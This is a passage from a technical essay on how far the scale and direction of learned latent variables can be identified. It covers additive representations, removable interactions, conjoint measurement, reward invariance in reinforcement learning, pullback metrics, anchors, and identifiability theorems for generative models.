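When neither of two inputs dominates the other, we can stretch either latent until the input with the higher value on it has the larger sum. In a larger collection, we can give the largest sum to any input that no other input equals or exceeds on all n latents. For each latent, we choose an S-shaped function that rises from almost 0 to almost 1 just below this input's value. The input's sum is then almost n, while every other input is lower on at least one latent and has a sum of at most about n − 1. So we can use the latent values to rule out dominated inputs, but not to determine which of the remaining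 inputs has the largest sum.

Dominance tells us little about how inputs compare when there are many latents. If the n latents are independent, one of two random inputs dominates the other with probability 2^(1−n), which is 50% for two latents, 6% for five and 0.2% for ten.

Once we know the direction of each latent, we can still rank all inputs in two ways. The first compares inputs on the most important latent and uses the others only to break ties, which rules out trade-offs. The second adds quantiles, but the reference population then determines how much a step on one latent counts against a step on another, so we would have to defend our choice of population.

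### Weights and exchange rates

Sums with unequal weights have the same problem as sums with equal weights. The score 2Z_1 + Z_2 is generally not a weighted sum of the learned latents, and applying the same weights to the learned latents gives a different score.

Exchange rates between latents also depend on the coordinates, because they are ratios of gradients. If a classifier's score is Y = Z_1 + Z_2, a small decrease in Z_1 requires an equal increase in Z_2 to keep Y constant, so the exchange rate is 1 everywhere. If the model learns Z_1³ instead of Z_1, the rate per unit of the learned latent is 1/3 at Z_1 = 1 and 1/12 at Z_1 = 2.

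We can describe trade-offs by referring to inputs. For example, "Giving photograph A the ball size of B and the lamp brightness of C leaves the score unchanged" is true in every equivalent model or in none. We can also compare two classifiers at the same input by how much of a drop in brightness offsets a small gain in size. The unknown slopes multiply both exchange rates by the same factor, so if one rate is twice the other in one model, it is twice the other in every equivalent model.

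### Whether an additive form exists

The sum Ẑ_1 + Ẑ_2 depends on the coordinates, but the following claim about an output Y does not: there are some functions a and b for which

Y = a(Z_1) + b(Z_2).

If this holds for the true latents, it also holds for the learned ones, with a ∘ h_1⁻¹ and b ∘ h_2⁻¹ in place of a and b, where h_1 and h_2 are the unknown maps.

When Y has a known scale, we can test the claim with four values. Take two inputs with latents (z_1, z_2) and (z'_1, z'_2), and exchange their first latents. If Y is additive, the two original inputs and the two exchanged ones have the same total:

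Y(z_1, z_2) + Y(z'_1, z'_2) − Y(z'_1, z_2) − Y(z_1, z'_2) = 0.

Conversely, if this difference is zero for all pairs, we can fix (z'_1, z'_2) as a reference and solve for Y(z_1, z_2). The result is Y(z_1, z'_2), which depends only on z_1, plus Y(z'_1, z_2) − Y(z'_1, z'_2), which depends only on z_2.

For Y = Z_1·Z_2 and the inputs A and B from above, the originals give 8 and 16, and the exchanged inputs, (4, 8) and (1, 4), give 32 and 4. The sums are 24 and 36, and their difference of −12 shows that this Y isn't additive. Every equivalent model gives −12, because swapping latents produces the same images in all of them. The test needs the exchanged combinations, so the earlier caution about combinations that never occur in the data applies here too.

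The sign of an interaction depends on which way each latent runs. Suppose brightness adds more to the score when the ball is large. Reversing the size latent flips the sign of this interaction, but reversing both latents leaves it unchanged.

### Interactions that a change of scale can remove

The test above fails when we don't know the spacing of Y's values, as when Y is itself a learned latent. For example, the test gives a difference of −12 for the product Z_1·Z_2 but 0 for its logarithm, log Z_1 + log Z_2.

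Suppose the outcome is a learned latent that tracks how strongly a shadow stands out. With a small ball, it is 1 under a dim lamp and 2 under a bright one. With a large ball, the values are 3 and 6. The table shows how much the bright lamp adds on three scales, each of which increases with the outcome.

| Scale of the outcome | Small ball | Large ball |
|---|---|---|
| y | 1 | 3 |
| log₂ y | 1 | 1 |
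| −1/y | 0.50 | 0.17 |

Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. Here the interaction is positive, absent or negative depending on the scale. *On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) brought this problem to the attention of memory researchers. Loftus imagined an experiment in which recall drops between 5 and 20 seconds, and drops further in one condition than in the other. Whether people forget faster in that condition depends on the function that links the quality of a stored memory to the probability of recall. Loftus drew four increasing functions that might do so. People forget faster in the condition with the larger drop under two of them, equally fast in both conditions under the third, and more slowly in the condition with the larger drop under the fourth.

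Only crossover interactions survive every change of the outcome's scale. If the bright lamp raises the outcome for small balls and lowers it for large ones, it does so on every increasing scale, and the two effects still have opposite signs if the scale is reversed. If each factor always moves the outcome in the same direction, rescaling can remove the interaction. For example, the bright lamp might raise the outcome from 1 to 2 for the small ball and from 3 to 6 for the large one. These ranges don't overlap, so an increasing map can make them equally long. If the values were instead 1 and 3 for the small ball and 2 and 6 for the large one, the lamp's ranges would overlap, but the ball's ranges, 1 to 2 and 3 to 6, would not. Making those equally long also removes the interaction, because the difference between the two effects is the same whichever factor we compare.

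The absence of an interaction can also depend on the scale used. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, give the example of a 100 km drive. Going from 40 to 50 km/h and from 60 to 70 km/h are equal steps in speed, but the first saves 30 minutes and the second about 14.

In a two-by-two table, let A and B be the main effects, each the sum of one pair of cells minus the sum of the other, and let I be the interaction, measured by the four-point difference. The first factor's effects at the two levels of the second are (A − I)/2 and (A + I)/2, which have the same sign exactly when |I| < |A|. The same holds for the second factor and B. So if the interaction is smaller in magnitude than both main effects, neither factor's effect changes sign, and a change of scale can remove the interaction. *Buy three but get only two* extends the point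 to main effects, arguing that the smallest of the three effects is always uninterpretable.

Partial knowledge of the scale can let us interpret some interactions. Suppose we know that the learned outcome flattens out as the true one rises. Converting back to the true outcome then stretches high values more than low ones. In the shadow example, the lamp's effect on the learned scale is larger at the high end, so it is larger there on the true scale too. Loftus shows that under such a map the only interactions we can't interpret are those in which the effect shrinks towards the high end.

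Few researchers seem to check any of this. Wagenmakers and colleagues found 66 significant two-by-two interactions in the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging*, of which four were clear crossovers. In most of the others, the lines stayed apart or only touched. Lines that touch imply that one factor has no effect at one level of the other, and a nonsignificant test can't establish that. Wagenmakers and colleagues also showed 100 psychology students and staff a removable interaction, and four recognised it as one.

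These arguments treat each cell of the table as a single value. If the cells are group means of a learned latent, even a crossover can disappear when the groups' distributions overlap. This happens for the reasons given earlier for comparisons of means, and using medians avoids it.

### Double cancellation

When each latent has only two levels, most interactions are removable. With three levels, a table can rule out an additive form even if we know only the order of its entries. Let Y = Z_1·(Z_1 + Z_2), and take the following values.

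| | Z_2 = 0 | Z_2 = 3 | Z_2 = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z_1 = 1 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Z_1 = 2 | 4 | 10 | 18 |
| Z_1 = 3 | 9 | 18 | 30 |

Y rises with both latents, so we could remove the interaction from any two-by-two part of the table. But no single rescaling F makes the whole table additive. Suppose F(Y) = a(Z_1) + b(Z_2). The two entries of 4 and the two entries of 18 give

a(1) + b(3) = a(2) + b(0) and a(2) + b(7) = a(3) + b(3).

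Adding these equations and cancelling a(2) and b(3) leaves a(1) + b(7) = a(3) + b(0). Then F(8) would equal F(9), which is impossible if F is increasing.

The general rule, called double cancellation, is that for any three values x_1, x_2, x_3 of the first latent and y_1, y_2, y_3 of the second, if Y(x_1, y_2) ≥ Y(x_2, y_1) and Y(x_2, y_3) ≥ Y(x_3, y_2), then Y(x_1, y_3) ≥ Y(x_3, y_1). The rule depends only on the order of the values of Y, so elementwise maps of the latents and increasing maps of Y don't affect whether it holds.

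Luce and Tukey (1964) built their theory of conjoint measurement around this rule. They wanted to show that psychologists could measure attributes such as ability without an operation like laying rods end to end. They proved that an additive form exists if the order obeys double cancellation and three further conditions hold: raising one latent has an effect in the same direction whatever the value of the other, changes in one latent can exactly offset changes in the other, and no difference is infinitely large compared with another. In a small table the offsetting condition usually fails, and then double cancellation doesn't guarantee an additive form. We can instead use linear programming to search for values of a and b that reproduce the observed order.

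According to *Additive Representation for Equally Spaced Structures* (Wakker, 1991), Gérard Debreu showed in 1960 that an independence condition is essentially enough for an additive representation when three or more latents matter. The condition is that if two inputs agree on some latents, which of them has the higher Y does not depend on the shared values. For two latents, Debreu had to add the hexagon condition, which is weaker than double cancellation.

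To see what the hexagon condition means, start at the point (2, 3) in the plane of Z_1 and Z_2, and call it O. Three curves pass through O: the line where Z_1 is 2, the line where Z_2 is 3, and the curve where Y has the same value as at O. Now walk from another point on the second line, say (3, 3):

1. Keep Y constant until Z_1 is 2.
2. Keep Z_2 constant until Y equals its value at O.
3. Keep Z_1 constant until Z_2 is 3.
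4. Repeat these three steps.

If Y is additive on some scale, the walk returns to its starting point. For Y = Z_1·(Z_1 + Z_2), it ends at (2.89, 3) instead. Each step depends only on which values are equal, so two laboratories with equivalent models follow the walk through the same inputs.

### The condition on derivatives

For smooth functions there is a test at each point. Let Y = g(z_1, z_2), let g_1 and g_2 be its partial derivatives, and suppose that neither is ever zero. If F(g) = a(z_1) + b(z_2), differentiating with respect to each latent gives

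F′(g)·g_1 = a′(z_1) and F′(g)·g_2 = b′(z_2).

Dividing the first equation by the second removes the unknown F:

g_1/g_2 = a′(z_1)/b′(z_2).

The logarithm of the right-hand side (of its absolute value, if the signs differ) is a function of z_1 minus a function of z_2. Its mixed derivative is therefore zero:

∂² log|g_1/g_2| / ∂z_1∂z_2 = 0.

The converse holds on a rectangle. If the mixed derivative is zero everywhere, then log|g_1/g_2| = p(z_1) − q(z_2) for some functions p and q. We choose a with slope exp(p), and b with slope exp(q) or −exp(q), whichever gives g_1/g_2 the right sign. The partial derivatives of a + b then have the same ratio as those of g at every point, so g is constant along each connected piece of a level curve of a + b. Each level curve is a single connected piece because a and b are strictly monotone. So g has one value on each curve, and a + b is a monotone function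 of g. If that function is decreasing, we change the signs of a and b.

A smooth elementwise map can't change whether this derivative is zero, just as it can't for the mixed derivative of ln p in the test for conditional independence. A smooth rescaling of Y multiplies g_1 and g_2 by the same number, so it leaves the derivative unchanged. For Z_1·(Z_1 + Z_2) the mixed derivative is −2/(2Z_1 + Z_2)², which is nonzero and confirms the result in the table.

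Engineers found this condition long before psychologists needed it. *Book Review* (2011), which discusses H. A. Evesham's history of nomography, the craft of calculating with printed scales and a ruler, traces it to a test that Paul de Saint-Robert presented in 1867. He wanted to know which equations a special slide rule could solve. One of the review's examples is z = 5x + 10y + 2xy. We can rewrite it as

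z + 25 = (2x + 10)·(y + 2.5),

and taking logarithms turns it into a sum. This should worry anyone who tests for interactions by adding a product term to a regression. A fitted equation of this form always becomes additive on another scale, unless one of the two factors changes sign within the data, and then there is a crossover.

Some additive forms are hard to spot. Doerfler (2011), in *Example of the Saint-Robert Criterion*, tests z = xy + √(1 + x²)·√(1 + y²). The ratio of its partial derivatives simplifies to √(1 + y²)/√(1 + x²), so the condition holds. For positive x and y, the additive form is arcosh z = arsinh x + arsinh y.

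Geometers study this expression as the curvature of a web of three families of curves in the plane, here the curves of constant Z_1, constant Z_2 and constant Y. *On the Blaschke conjecture for 3-webs* gives the curvature as the mixed derivative above divided by −g_1·g_2. *An invitation to web geometry* (2011) proves that the curvature is zero everywhere exactly when all small hexagons close, and exactly when the web is equivalent to the one formed by the curves of constant x, constant y and constant x + y.

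A lemma in the same book has a practical consequence. Near any point, suitable rescalings turn Y into

x + y + xy(x − y)(k + higher-order terms),

where k is a constant. Any smooth output with nonzero derivatives therefore looks additive at close range, and the departure is of third order. If we halve the range of inputs, we shrink it by a factor of about eight. A test on similar inputs will rarely reject additivity, so we should spread the inputs widely before we conclude anything from a pass.

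When an additive form exists, it also gives information about magnitudes. Suppose a(Z_1) + b(Z_2) and c(Z_1) + d(Z_2) both represent the same order of Y. Then c + d = φ(a + b) for some increasing φ. If φ is smooth, taking the mixed derivative of both sides gives φ″ = 0, so φ only changes the unit and the zero point. We can then say that one step in size contributes twice as much to Y as another, but the spacing of sizes may be different for another output.

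### Goals known only by their order

Suppose we train an agent to make a learned latent as high as possible, and we know the latent's direction but nothing else about its scale. If the agent knows exactly what each action leads to and only the final outcome counts, it picks the same action under every increasing map of the latent.

Risk changes this. If A is a coin flip between outcomes 1 and 8, and the alternative is outcome 4 for certain, the averages are 4.5 and 4, so the agent chooses the coin flip. In base-2 logarithms the averages are 1.5 and 2, so it chooses the certain outcome.

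Adding rewards over time raises the same problem. Suppose A gives a reward of 1 and then 8, while B gives 4 and then 4. The totals are the sums from the start of this section, and their order depends on the coordinate. But both steps now use the same latent, and so the same unknown function, which lets us settle more comparisons. For example, rewards of 8 and then 2 have a higher total than rewards of 1 and then 7 under every increasing map, even though the second path is ahead at the second step. This is because the first path's best reward is higher than the second's best, and its worst is higher than the second's worst. This is the earlier condition of stochastic dominance, applied to steps instead of people. If later rewards count for less, we have to weight the steps accordingly before we check the condition.

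To compare the total rewards of paths that differ in length, we need to know the zero point of the reward as well. Three steps with a reward of 1 each give a total of 3, which is more than a single step with a reward of 2. If the model learns the reward minus 3, the totals become −6 and −1, and the agent picks the shorter path.

### Which changes to a reward preserve the best behaviour

Researchers in reinforcement learning face a related problem when they infer a reward function from human behaviour or judgements. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which reward functions are consistent with different kinds of data, and whether the differences between them matter for the intended use. In the paper, an agent moves between states by choosing actions. It receives a reward R(s, a, s′) when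 action a takes it from state s to state s′, and rewards are discounted by a factor γ below 1 for each later step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total discounted reward.

Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant preserves the optimal policies. So does potential shaping, a change that researchers have known since 1999. It picks any function Φ of the state, with the value 0 at terminal states, and replaces R by

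R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole path, the added terms cancel in pairs and leave −Φ of the starting state, which does not depend on what the agent does.

With γ = 0.9, the discounted totals of paths A and B are 1 + 0.9·8 = 8.2 and 4 + 0.9·4 = 7.6, so the agent's optimal choice is A. If Φ is 5 at the middle state of path A and 0 elsewhere, shaping changes the rewards along A to 5.5 and 3, but the total is still 8.2. Shaping therefore reverses the order of A's two rewards without affecting the choice. The logarithm keeps the order of all rewards, but it changes the totals to 2.7 for A and 3.8 for B, so B becomes optimal. Preserving the order of rewards is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for preserving the best policy.

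A third safe change, S′-redistribution, shifts reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same. Skalse and colleagues also characterise all safe changes at once. A new reward R′ has the same optimal policies as R exactly when some function Ψ of the state satisfies

E[R′(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality for the actions that are optimal under R and for no others. Here S′ is the random next state. Ψ plays the part of the new optimal value, the best expected total from each state, and the condition says that only the old optimal actions attain it.

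Which rewards are indistinguishable depends on the environment. Suppose an action leads to two states with equal probability, and the rewards are 0 and 2. Rewards of 10 and −8 have the same average, 1, so every policy has the same expected reward under both pairs. If the probabilities change to 90% and 10%, the averages become 0.2 and 8.2. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if data determine a reward only up to such redistribution, and a new environment changes the probabilities of an action's results, the action's expected reward there can be anything.

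They also examine comparisons, in which a person says which of two pieces of behaviour has the higher total reward. Error-free comparisons of short and long pieces don't determine the rewards for steps that can't happen. They determine the other rewards at least up to an increasing map that keeps zero at zero, and in some environments up to a change of unit. Knowing only the order of total rewards doesn't guarantee an optimal policy when actions have random results, for the reason the coin flip showed.

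More informative data narrow the class. Choices between gambles over whole paths fix the total rewards up to a unit and a zero point, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of utility. Noisy comparisons can reveal more than perfect ones. If people err more often when two totals are close, and we know the formula for their errors, we can infer the size of the differences from the error rates. Skalse and colleagues caution that this inference relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. We'd be reluctant to trust a scale based on such a formula unless someone had checked it against choices between gambles.

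### Pursuit and avoidance

Not knowing a latent's direction does more damage than not knowing its spacing. If the learned latent decreases as the true one increases, an agent that maximizes the learned latent minimizes the true one. Comparisons of behaviour don't have this problem, because people indicate which of two options they prefer. When a latent is learned from images alone, a model that would lead the agent to pursue an outcome fits the images exactly as well as one that would lead the agent to avoid it. A goal that combines ten latents has 1,024 possible patterns of reversal, so it needs ten outside facts, one to fix the direction of each latent.

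Some goals don't require knowing which direction of the latent means larger, such as "give the ball the size it has in photograph B" or "keep the size between those in A and C". But "get as close as possible to the size in B" is unreliable when the agent can't reach that size exactly, because the unknown map may change whether a slightly too small ball or a slightly too large one counts as closer.

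## Where magnitudes can come from

An agent that has to bring a ball as close as possible to a given size needs to know how far apart two sizes are, which it can't work out from the order of the learned values. That information can come from distances between the observations, from inputs whose true values we know, or from stronger assumptions about the decoder and the latents.

### Measuring a step by how much the observation changes

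Two laboratories may encode size differently, but they look at the same photographs. Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, use this to define latent distances that don't depend on the coordinates. Take a small step v from a point z in the latent space. The decoder turns it into a change J(z)v in the observation, where J is the decoder's Jacobian, and we can measure that change in the units of the data. The rule that gives every small step this length is called the pullback metric. If we compare observations by ordinary Euclidean distance, the squared length is

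‖J(z)v‖² = vᵀJ(z)ᵀJ(z)v.

For a longer path γ(t), with t running from 0 to 1, we add up the small steps and get the length of the decoded path:

L(γ) = ∫₀¹ ‖d f(γ(t))/dt‖ dt.

The geodesic distance between two latent points is the length of the shortest path between them.

Now let a smooth invertible map A convert the first model's latents into the second's, so that f̂(A(z)) = f(z). The path γ in the first model becomes A(γ) in the second. Both decode to the same sequence of observations, so they have the same length. Every path between two points in one model corresponds to a path of the same length in the other, so the shortest lengths agree too. This holds even if A mixes all the latents, so geodesic distances are determined even where no theorem shows that the latents can be separated from one another. Syrota and colleagues prove the same for angles, areas and volumes. They assume that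 the latent space is compact, that the decoder is smooth and maps distinct latent points to distinct observations, that its Jacobian has full column rank, and that all the models cover the same set of observations.

For a single latent we can use a simpler quantity. Hold the other latents at their values in one photograph and move latent i from a to b. The decoded path has length

D_i(a, b) = ∫ₐᵇ ‖∂f/∂z_i‖ dz_i.

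If another model learns t = h(z_i) with h increasing, its partial derivative has the norm ‖∂f/∂z_i‖/h′(z_i), while dt = h′(z_i)dz_i. The factors of h′(z_i) cancel, so the integral from h(a) to h(b) is again D_i(a, b). If h is decreasing, the only change is that the limits of integration swap. Unlike geodesic distance, D_i requires latents known up to an elementwise map, because otherwise "holding the other latents fixed" means something different in each model.

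D_i can also be longer than the geodesic distance. Suppose a ball sits at the end of a rod, the latents are the rod's length and angle, and we observe the ball's position. If the rod is 1 m long and turns by 90 degrees, the ball travels 1.57 m along an arc. The geodesic distance is 1.41 m, because the shortest path is a straight line, along which the rod shortens and then lengthens again.

Once we pick a photograph as the zero point, D_i gives the latent a coordinate in the units of the data, and only its direction is undetermined. We can then compare gaps between values of the latent, but these gaps measure how much the picture changes. Suppose a bright disc with a slightly blurred edge grows on a dark background. Only pixels along the edge change, and the edge's length is proportional to the diameter z. The norm of the derivative is the square root of a sum over these pixels, so it grows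 like √z, and D(a, b) is proportional to b^1.5 − a^1.5. Growing from 4 to 5 cm is then 1.74 times as large a step as growing from 1 to 2 cm, although both add 1 cm to the diameter. This ratio is the same in all equivalent models. If a brighter lamp doubles the contrast, every step in size becomes twice as long, so we also have to state the brightness at which we held the lamp fixed.

### Do retrained models agree on distances?

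To test their theory, Syrota and colleagues trained 30 models from different random starting points and chose 100 pairs of test images. For each pair, they computed the geodesic and Euclidean distances between the two images' latent points in every model. They then divided the standard deviation of each type of distance across the 30 models by its mean. This coefficient of variation would be 0 if the models agreed perfectly.

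One experiment used three classes of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with two latents and a decoder that is injective by construction. The other used the CelebA face dataset, with 64 latents and an ordinary decoder that may map two latent points to the same image. Geodesic distances varied less on average in both experiments, so the t statistics for the difference are negative (−8.64 on MNIST and −22.33 on CelebA).

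Both reported p-values are 1.00. The null hypothesis was the claim that the experiment was meant to support, that geodesic distances vary less than Euclidean ones, so these p-values mean only that the data gave no reason to reject that claim. The usual test would start from the opposite null hypothesis, that geodesic distances vary at least as much as Euclidean ones, and these t statistics would reject it with p-values close to 0.

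We still read the result with some care, because the t-test treats the 100 pairs as independent, although the same 30 models produced all the distances. The paper also shows histograms of the coefficients but no averages, so we know the direction of the difference better than its size. And a coefficient of variation rises even when the models differ only in the size of their units.

A later comparison avoids that last problem by using correlations, which don't depend on the unit. In *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations*, Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues (2026) trained models with two different priors, the distributions assumed for the latents. Across priors, pullback distances correlated above 0.97 on both MNIST and FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, while Euclidean distances correlated at only 0.71 and 0.61. Finding the shortest path requires a separate optimisation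 for every pair of points, so to save computing time the researchers measured lengths along straight lines in the latent space. These lengths can't be shorter than the geodesic distance, but they can be longer.

Paths can also cross regions without data, where nothing constrains the decoder. Both papers deal with this by training eight decoders together, so that paths are longer where the decoders disagree.

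We can sometimes match two models using shared distances instead of shared inputs. For a single latent, suppose both laboratories convert their values to path lengths, and the inputs bunch together at one end of the scale and thin out at the other. Both models show the same lopsided distribution, so we can tell whether their scales run in the same direction, though not which end means "larger". If the distribution is symmetric, we can't tell whether the directions match. Syrota and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that distances and the distribution of the data determine the map between two models exactly when the data have no symmetry that preserves both. Faces nearly have such a symmetry, since a mirror image of a face is about as common as the original. On CelebA, 28 of 35 matching attempts succeeded, and the failed ones paired faces with their mirror images.

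Yu, Inal and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations*, also use the pullback metric to relate separately trained models. They assume the models describe approximately the same set of data. If one model leaves out part of that set, distances across the missing part won't match between the models.

### The choice of a metric for the data

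Syrota and colleagues (2025) raise the objection that using a data metric only replaces an unknown scale for the latent with a chosen scale for the data. They reply that most data come with units of measurement, that an explicit choice makes an analysis more transparent, and that they use the data metric only over very small steps. The small steps matter for pictures. When a ball moves sideways, the pixel distance to the starting picture stops growing once the ball no longer overlaps its old position, but the length of the path, summed over small steps, keeps growing.

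We find the point about units less convincing, because units set the scale of each observed variable but don't determine how to combine several. Suppose one latent step raises a child's height by 3 cm and weight by 4 kg, and another raises only the height, by 6 cm. In centimetres and kilograms, the steps have lengths 5 and 6. In metres and kilograms, they have lengths 4.00 and 0.06. Which step is longer depends on the choice of units, so combining observed variables has the same problem as adding latents.

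Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, argue that pixel distance is a poor guide to how people see images, and that the pullback metric has the same fault. They instead measure changes in the activations of vision models trained to resist tiny misleading changes to an image. *Geodesic Calculus on Implicitly Defined Latent Manifolds* (2025) lists another option, the Fisher–Rao metric, which compares the probability distributions that a decoder outputs. Each choice gives the latent a different spacing, and the model's fit does not favour any of them. The distances depend on both the data and the metric we stipulate, so a claim such as "this step is 1.74 times that one" should name the metric.

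Syrota and colleagues show that ordinary Euclidean distances between latents agree with the pullback metric only if the decoded observations form a flat surface. A rolled-up sheet of paper counts as flat because rolling doesn't change distances within the sheet, but a globe doesn't because every flat map of it distorts some distances. Flatness is a strong restriction with two or more latents, but no restriction with one, because a curve can be straightened without stretching it.

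If assumptions determine the latents completely, they also determine the Euclidean distances between them, however curved the decoder is. We therefore think the paper goes too far in concluding that Euclidean latent distances are either not identifiable or require a flat decoder. That conclusion holds if latent distances are meant to match distances in the data.

### Inputs with known values

An anchor is an input for which we know the true latent value from outside the model, such as a photograph of a ball that someone has measured. As we saw, two anchors with different values settle the latent's direction if its values fill an interval. (A latent with gaps needs two anchors in each piece.)

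Suppose photographs of a 10 cm ball and a 20 cm ball have the learned values 3 and 7, and a new photograph has the value 5. The new ball measures between 10 and 20 cm. Order alone doesn't establish that it measures 15 cm, or any other size in that range, because for every v between 10 and 20 some increasing function passes through the points (3, 10), (5, v) and (7, 20).

More anchors narrow the interval. If a 15 cm anchor has a learned value above 5, the new ball measures between 10 and 15 cm. If a 12 cm anchor also has a learned value below 5, the interval narrows to between 12 and 15 cm. Only the nearest anchor on each side matters. If we can photograph balls of any size, we can choose each new anchor at the midpoint of the current interval. Each one then halves the interval, so seven reduce it from 10 cm to less than 1 mm.

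Often we can't choose the anchors' true values. If the latent is disease severity and measuring it takes a biopsy, we have to choose patients before we know their severity. With m randomly chosen anchors, the gap around a new input contains on average 2/(m + 2) of the population, counting the open stretches at both ends. This is 10% for 18 anchors and 2% for 98. The gap's width in true units depends on how the latent is distributed there, and the anchors give no upper bound on the true value of an input above the highest anchor.

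Bounds on single inputs also give bounds on differences and averages. Let A lie between anchors at 10 and 12, B between 12 and 15, and C between 15 and 20. Then C exceeds A by more than 3 but less than 10, and the mean of all three is between 12.3 and 15.7.

Anchors can settle comparisons that order leaves open. Neither of the groups (1, 16) and (6, 6) dominates the other, so an increasing map can give either one the higher mean. But suppose the latent can't be negative, an anchor with a true value of 15 ranks below the 16, and an anchor with a true value of 7 ranks above the 6s. Then the first group's true mean is above 7.5 and the second's is below 7.

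If we know something about the slope of the map, we need fewer anchors. Suppose the true size rises by between 1 and 4 cm for each unit of the learned latent. With anchors (3, 10) and (7, 20), the ball in the photograph with learned value 5 must be between 12 and 18 cm.

Anchors can also reveal a bad model. When the anchors are sorted by true value, their learned values must either all rise or all fall. If the learned latent had nothing to do with size, five anchors of different sizes would have a 2/5!, or about 1.7%, chance of passing this check. The anchors should differ in the other latents too, because a learned latent that mixes size with brightness may still order the balls correctly if they are all lit by the same lamp. The two anchors that determine the direction should be far apart in size, since measurement errors could put balls of 10 and 11 cm in the wrong order.

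The magnitudes on this scale come from a ruler or a biopsy, not from the model, and in that sense the scale is discovered. But a finite number of anchors gives only bounds on the magnitudes, so the result is between an ordinal and an interval scale.

### Assumptions that leave less freedom

Some theorems make assumptions strong enough to exclude most of the unknown functions. The table shows which functions remain for each latent, and how many anchors would determine all its values if the assumptions were true. The first row applies only if some other condition has already separated the latents.

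| Assumption | Remaining maps | Scale type | Anchors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed latent distribution | Identity or a reversal | No rescaling left, direction unknown | One, away from the median |
| Fixed distributions in enough environments | Identity | No rescaling left | None |
| Piecewise affine decoder and Gaussian mixture | az + b, a ≠ 0 | Interval, direction unknown | Two |
| Linear decoder | az, a ≠ 0 | Ratio, direction unknown | One, not at zero |

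### Fixing the latent distributions

Most of the theorems so far let the learner estimate the latent distributions along with the decoder. Xi and Bloem-Reddy show that if we fix these distributions before training and have data from several environments, we can exclude even the maps that blend latents.

Let the latents have the density p_0 in one environment and p_1 in another, and let A be a map that preserves both distributions. Then

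p_0(z) = p_0(A(z))·|det J_A(z)| and p_1(z) = p_1(A(z))·|det J_A(z)|.

Dividing the second equation by the first removes the volume factor, so the ratio p_1/p_0 is the same at z and at A(z). Suppose a single latent is normal with variance 1 in both environments, with mean 0 in the first and 1 in the second. The ratio is then exp(z − ½), which never takes the same value twice, so A(z) = z. For n such latents, n + 1 environments are enough if the differences between the environments' mean vectors point in n independent directions. When the learner has to estimate the distributions, Gaussian latents whose means alone change are the case in which the iVAE theorem does not guarantee that the latents can be separated.

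But we choose the scale when we fix the distribution. Suppose diameters are spread evenly between 1 and 5 cm, and we fix a standard normal distribution for the size latent. Balls of 3, 4 and 4.9 cm get the values 0, 0.67 and 1.96, so the step of 0.9 cm looks almost twice as large as the step of 1 cm. This is the quantile coordinate again, stretched at both ends. If we fix a skewed distribution instead, reversing the latent moves the stretching from one end of the size range to the other, so we can't even compare gaps until we know whether the latent increases or decreases with size.

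With data from one environment, we can't test our choice of distribution for a single latent, because we can adjust the decoder to fit it. With two environments we can partly test the choice, because smooth invertible maps don't change the KL divergence between the environments. That divergence is 0.5 nats for the two normal distributions above, so if the environments in the data differ by 0.3 nats, no decoder will fit. A good fit still doesn't confirm the spacing, since we could have fixed the distributions of exp(Z) in both environments and fitted the data equally well. Xi and Bloem-Reddy consider it unresolved how to choose the fixed distributions, and they recommend publishing them with the results.

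Restricting the decoder can also give a unique solution from a single environment. The decoder must have as many outputs as latents, and the first observed variable must be an increasing function of the first latent alone. The second must depend only on the first two latents and increase with the second, and so on. If we require the latents to be independent and uniform, the unique solution is the Darmois construction, which depends on the order in which we list the observed variables. Uniqueness therefore doesn't show that a model has found the latents that generated the data.

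### Gaussian mixtures and piecewise affine decoders

In *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information*, Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues (2022) assume that the latents follow a mixture of Gaussians and that the decoder is piecewise affine. Such a decoder, for example a neural network with ReLU activations, divides the latent space into regions and is a linear function plus a constant in each. The learner needs no auxiliary variable and doesn't have to know the number of Gaussians.

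With one latent and continuous, injective decoders, the cube is no longer possible. If two models of this kind fit the same data, the function h between their latents must be piecewise affine, which rules out the cube. The function also cannot have a kink. If its slope changed from 1 to 2 at some point, the density of h(Z) would drop by half there, but the density of a Gaussian mixture has no jumps. So h has one slope everywhere, and h(z) = az + b.

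With several latents, these assumptions determine the latent vector only up to an affine map, which may still mix the latents. Kivva and colleagues rule out mixing by also assuming that the latents are independent within each Gaussian and that, for some pair of Gaussians, the ratio of the two variances differs from latent to latent. The values of a and b remain undetermined, because an affine function of a Gaussian mixture is also a Gaussian mixture. The result needs both the Gaussian mixture and the piecewise affine decoder. With an arbitrary decoder, some function turns any Gaussian mixture into any other, and with arbitrary latent distributions, quite different piecewise affine decoders can produce the same data.

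If the assumptions are true, we discover the spacing from the data. Kivva and colleagues caution that a piecewise affine decoder may not describe real problems accurately. They count it as an advantage that their models can approximate any distribution. But this means that a model that learns nearly the cube of a latent can also fit as closely as we like, given enough regions and Gaussians. We therefore worry that, with finite data, the choice between that model and one with the right spacing may depend on a preference for simpler models and not on evidence about the ball. In 50 small simulations, the true parameters always gave the highest likelihood, but this doesn't settle the matter because the data came from one-layer ReLU networks with two or three Gaussians.

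### Linear decoders

Song and colleagues assume a linear decoder for the activations of language models, and they train a linear encoder to match. As we saw with steering, each latent is then known up to a constant factor, and zero is the value at which it contributes nothing to the activations. If the decoder may also add an unknown constant, we lose the zero point, and each latent is known only on an interval scale.

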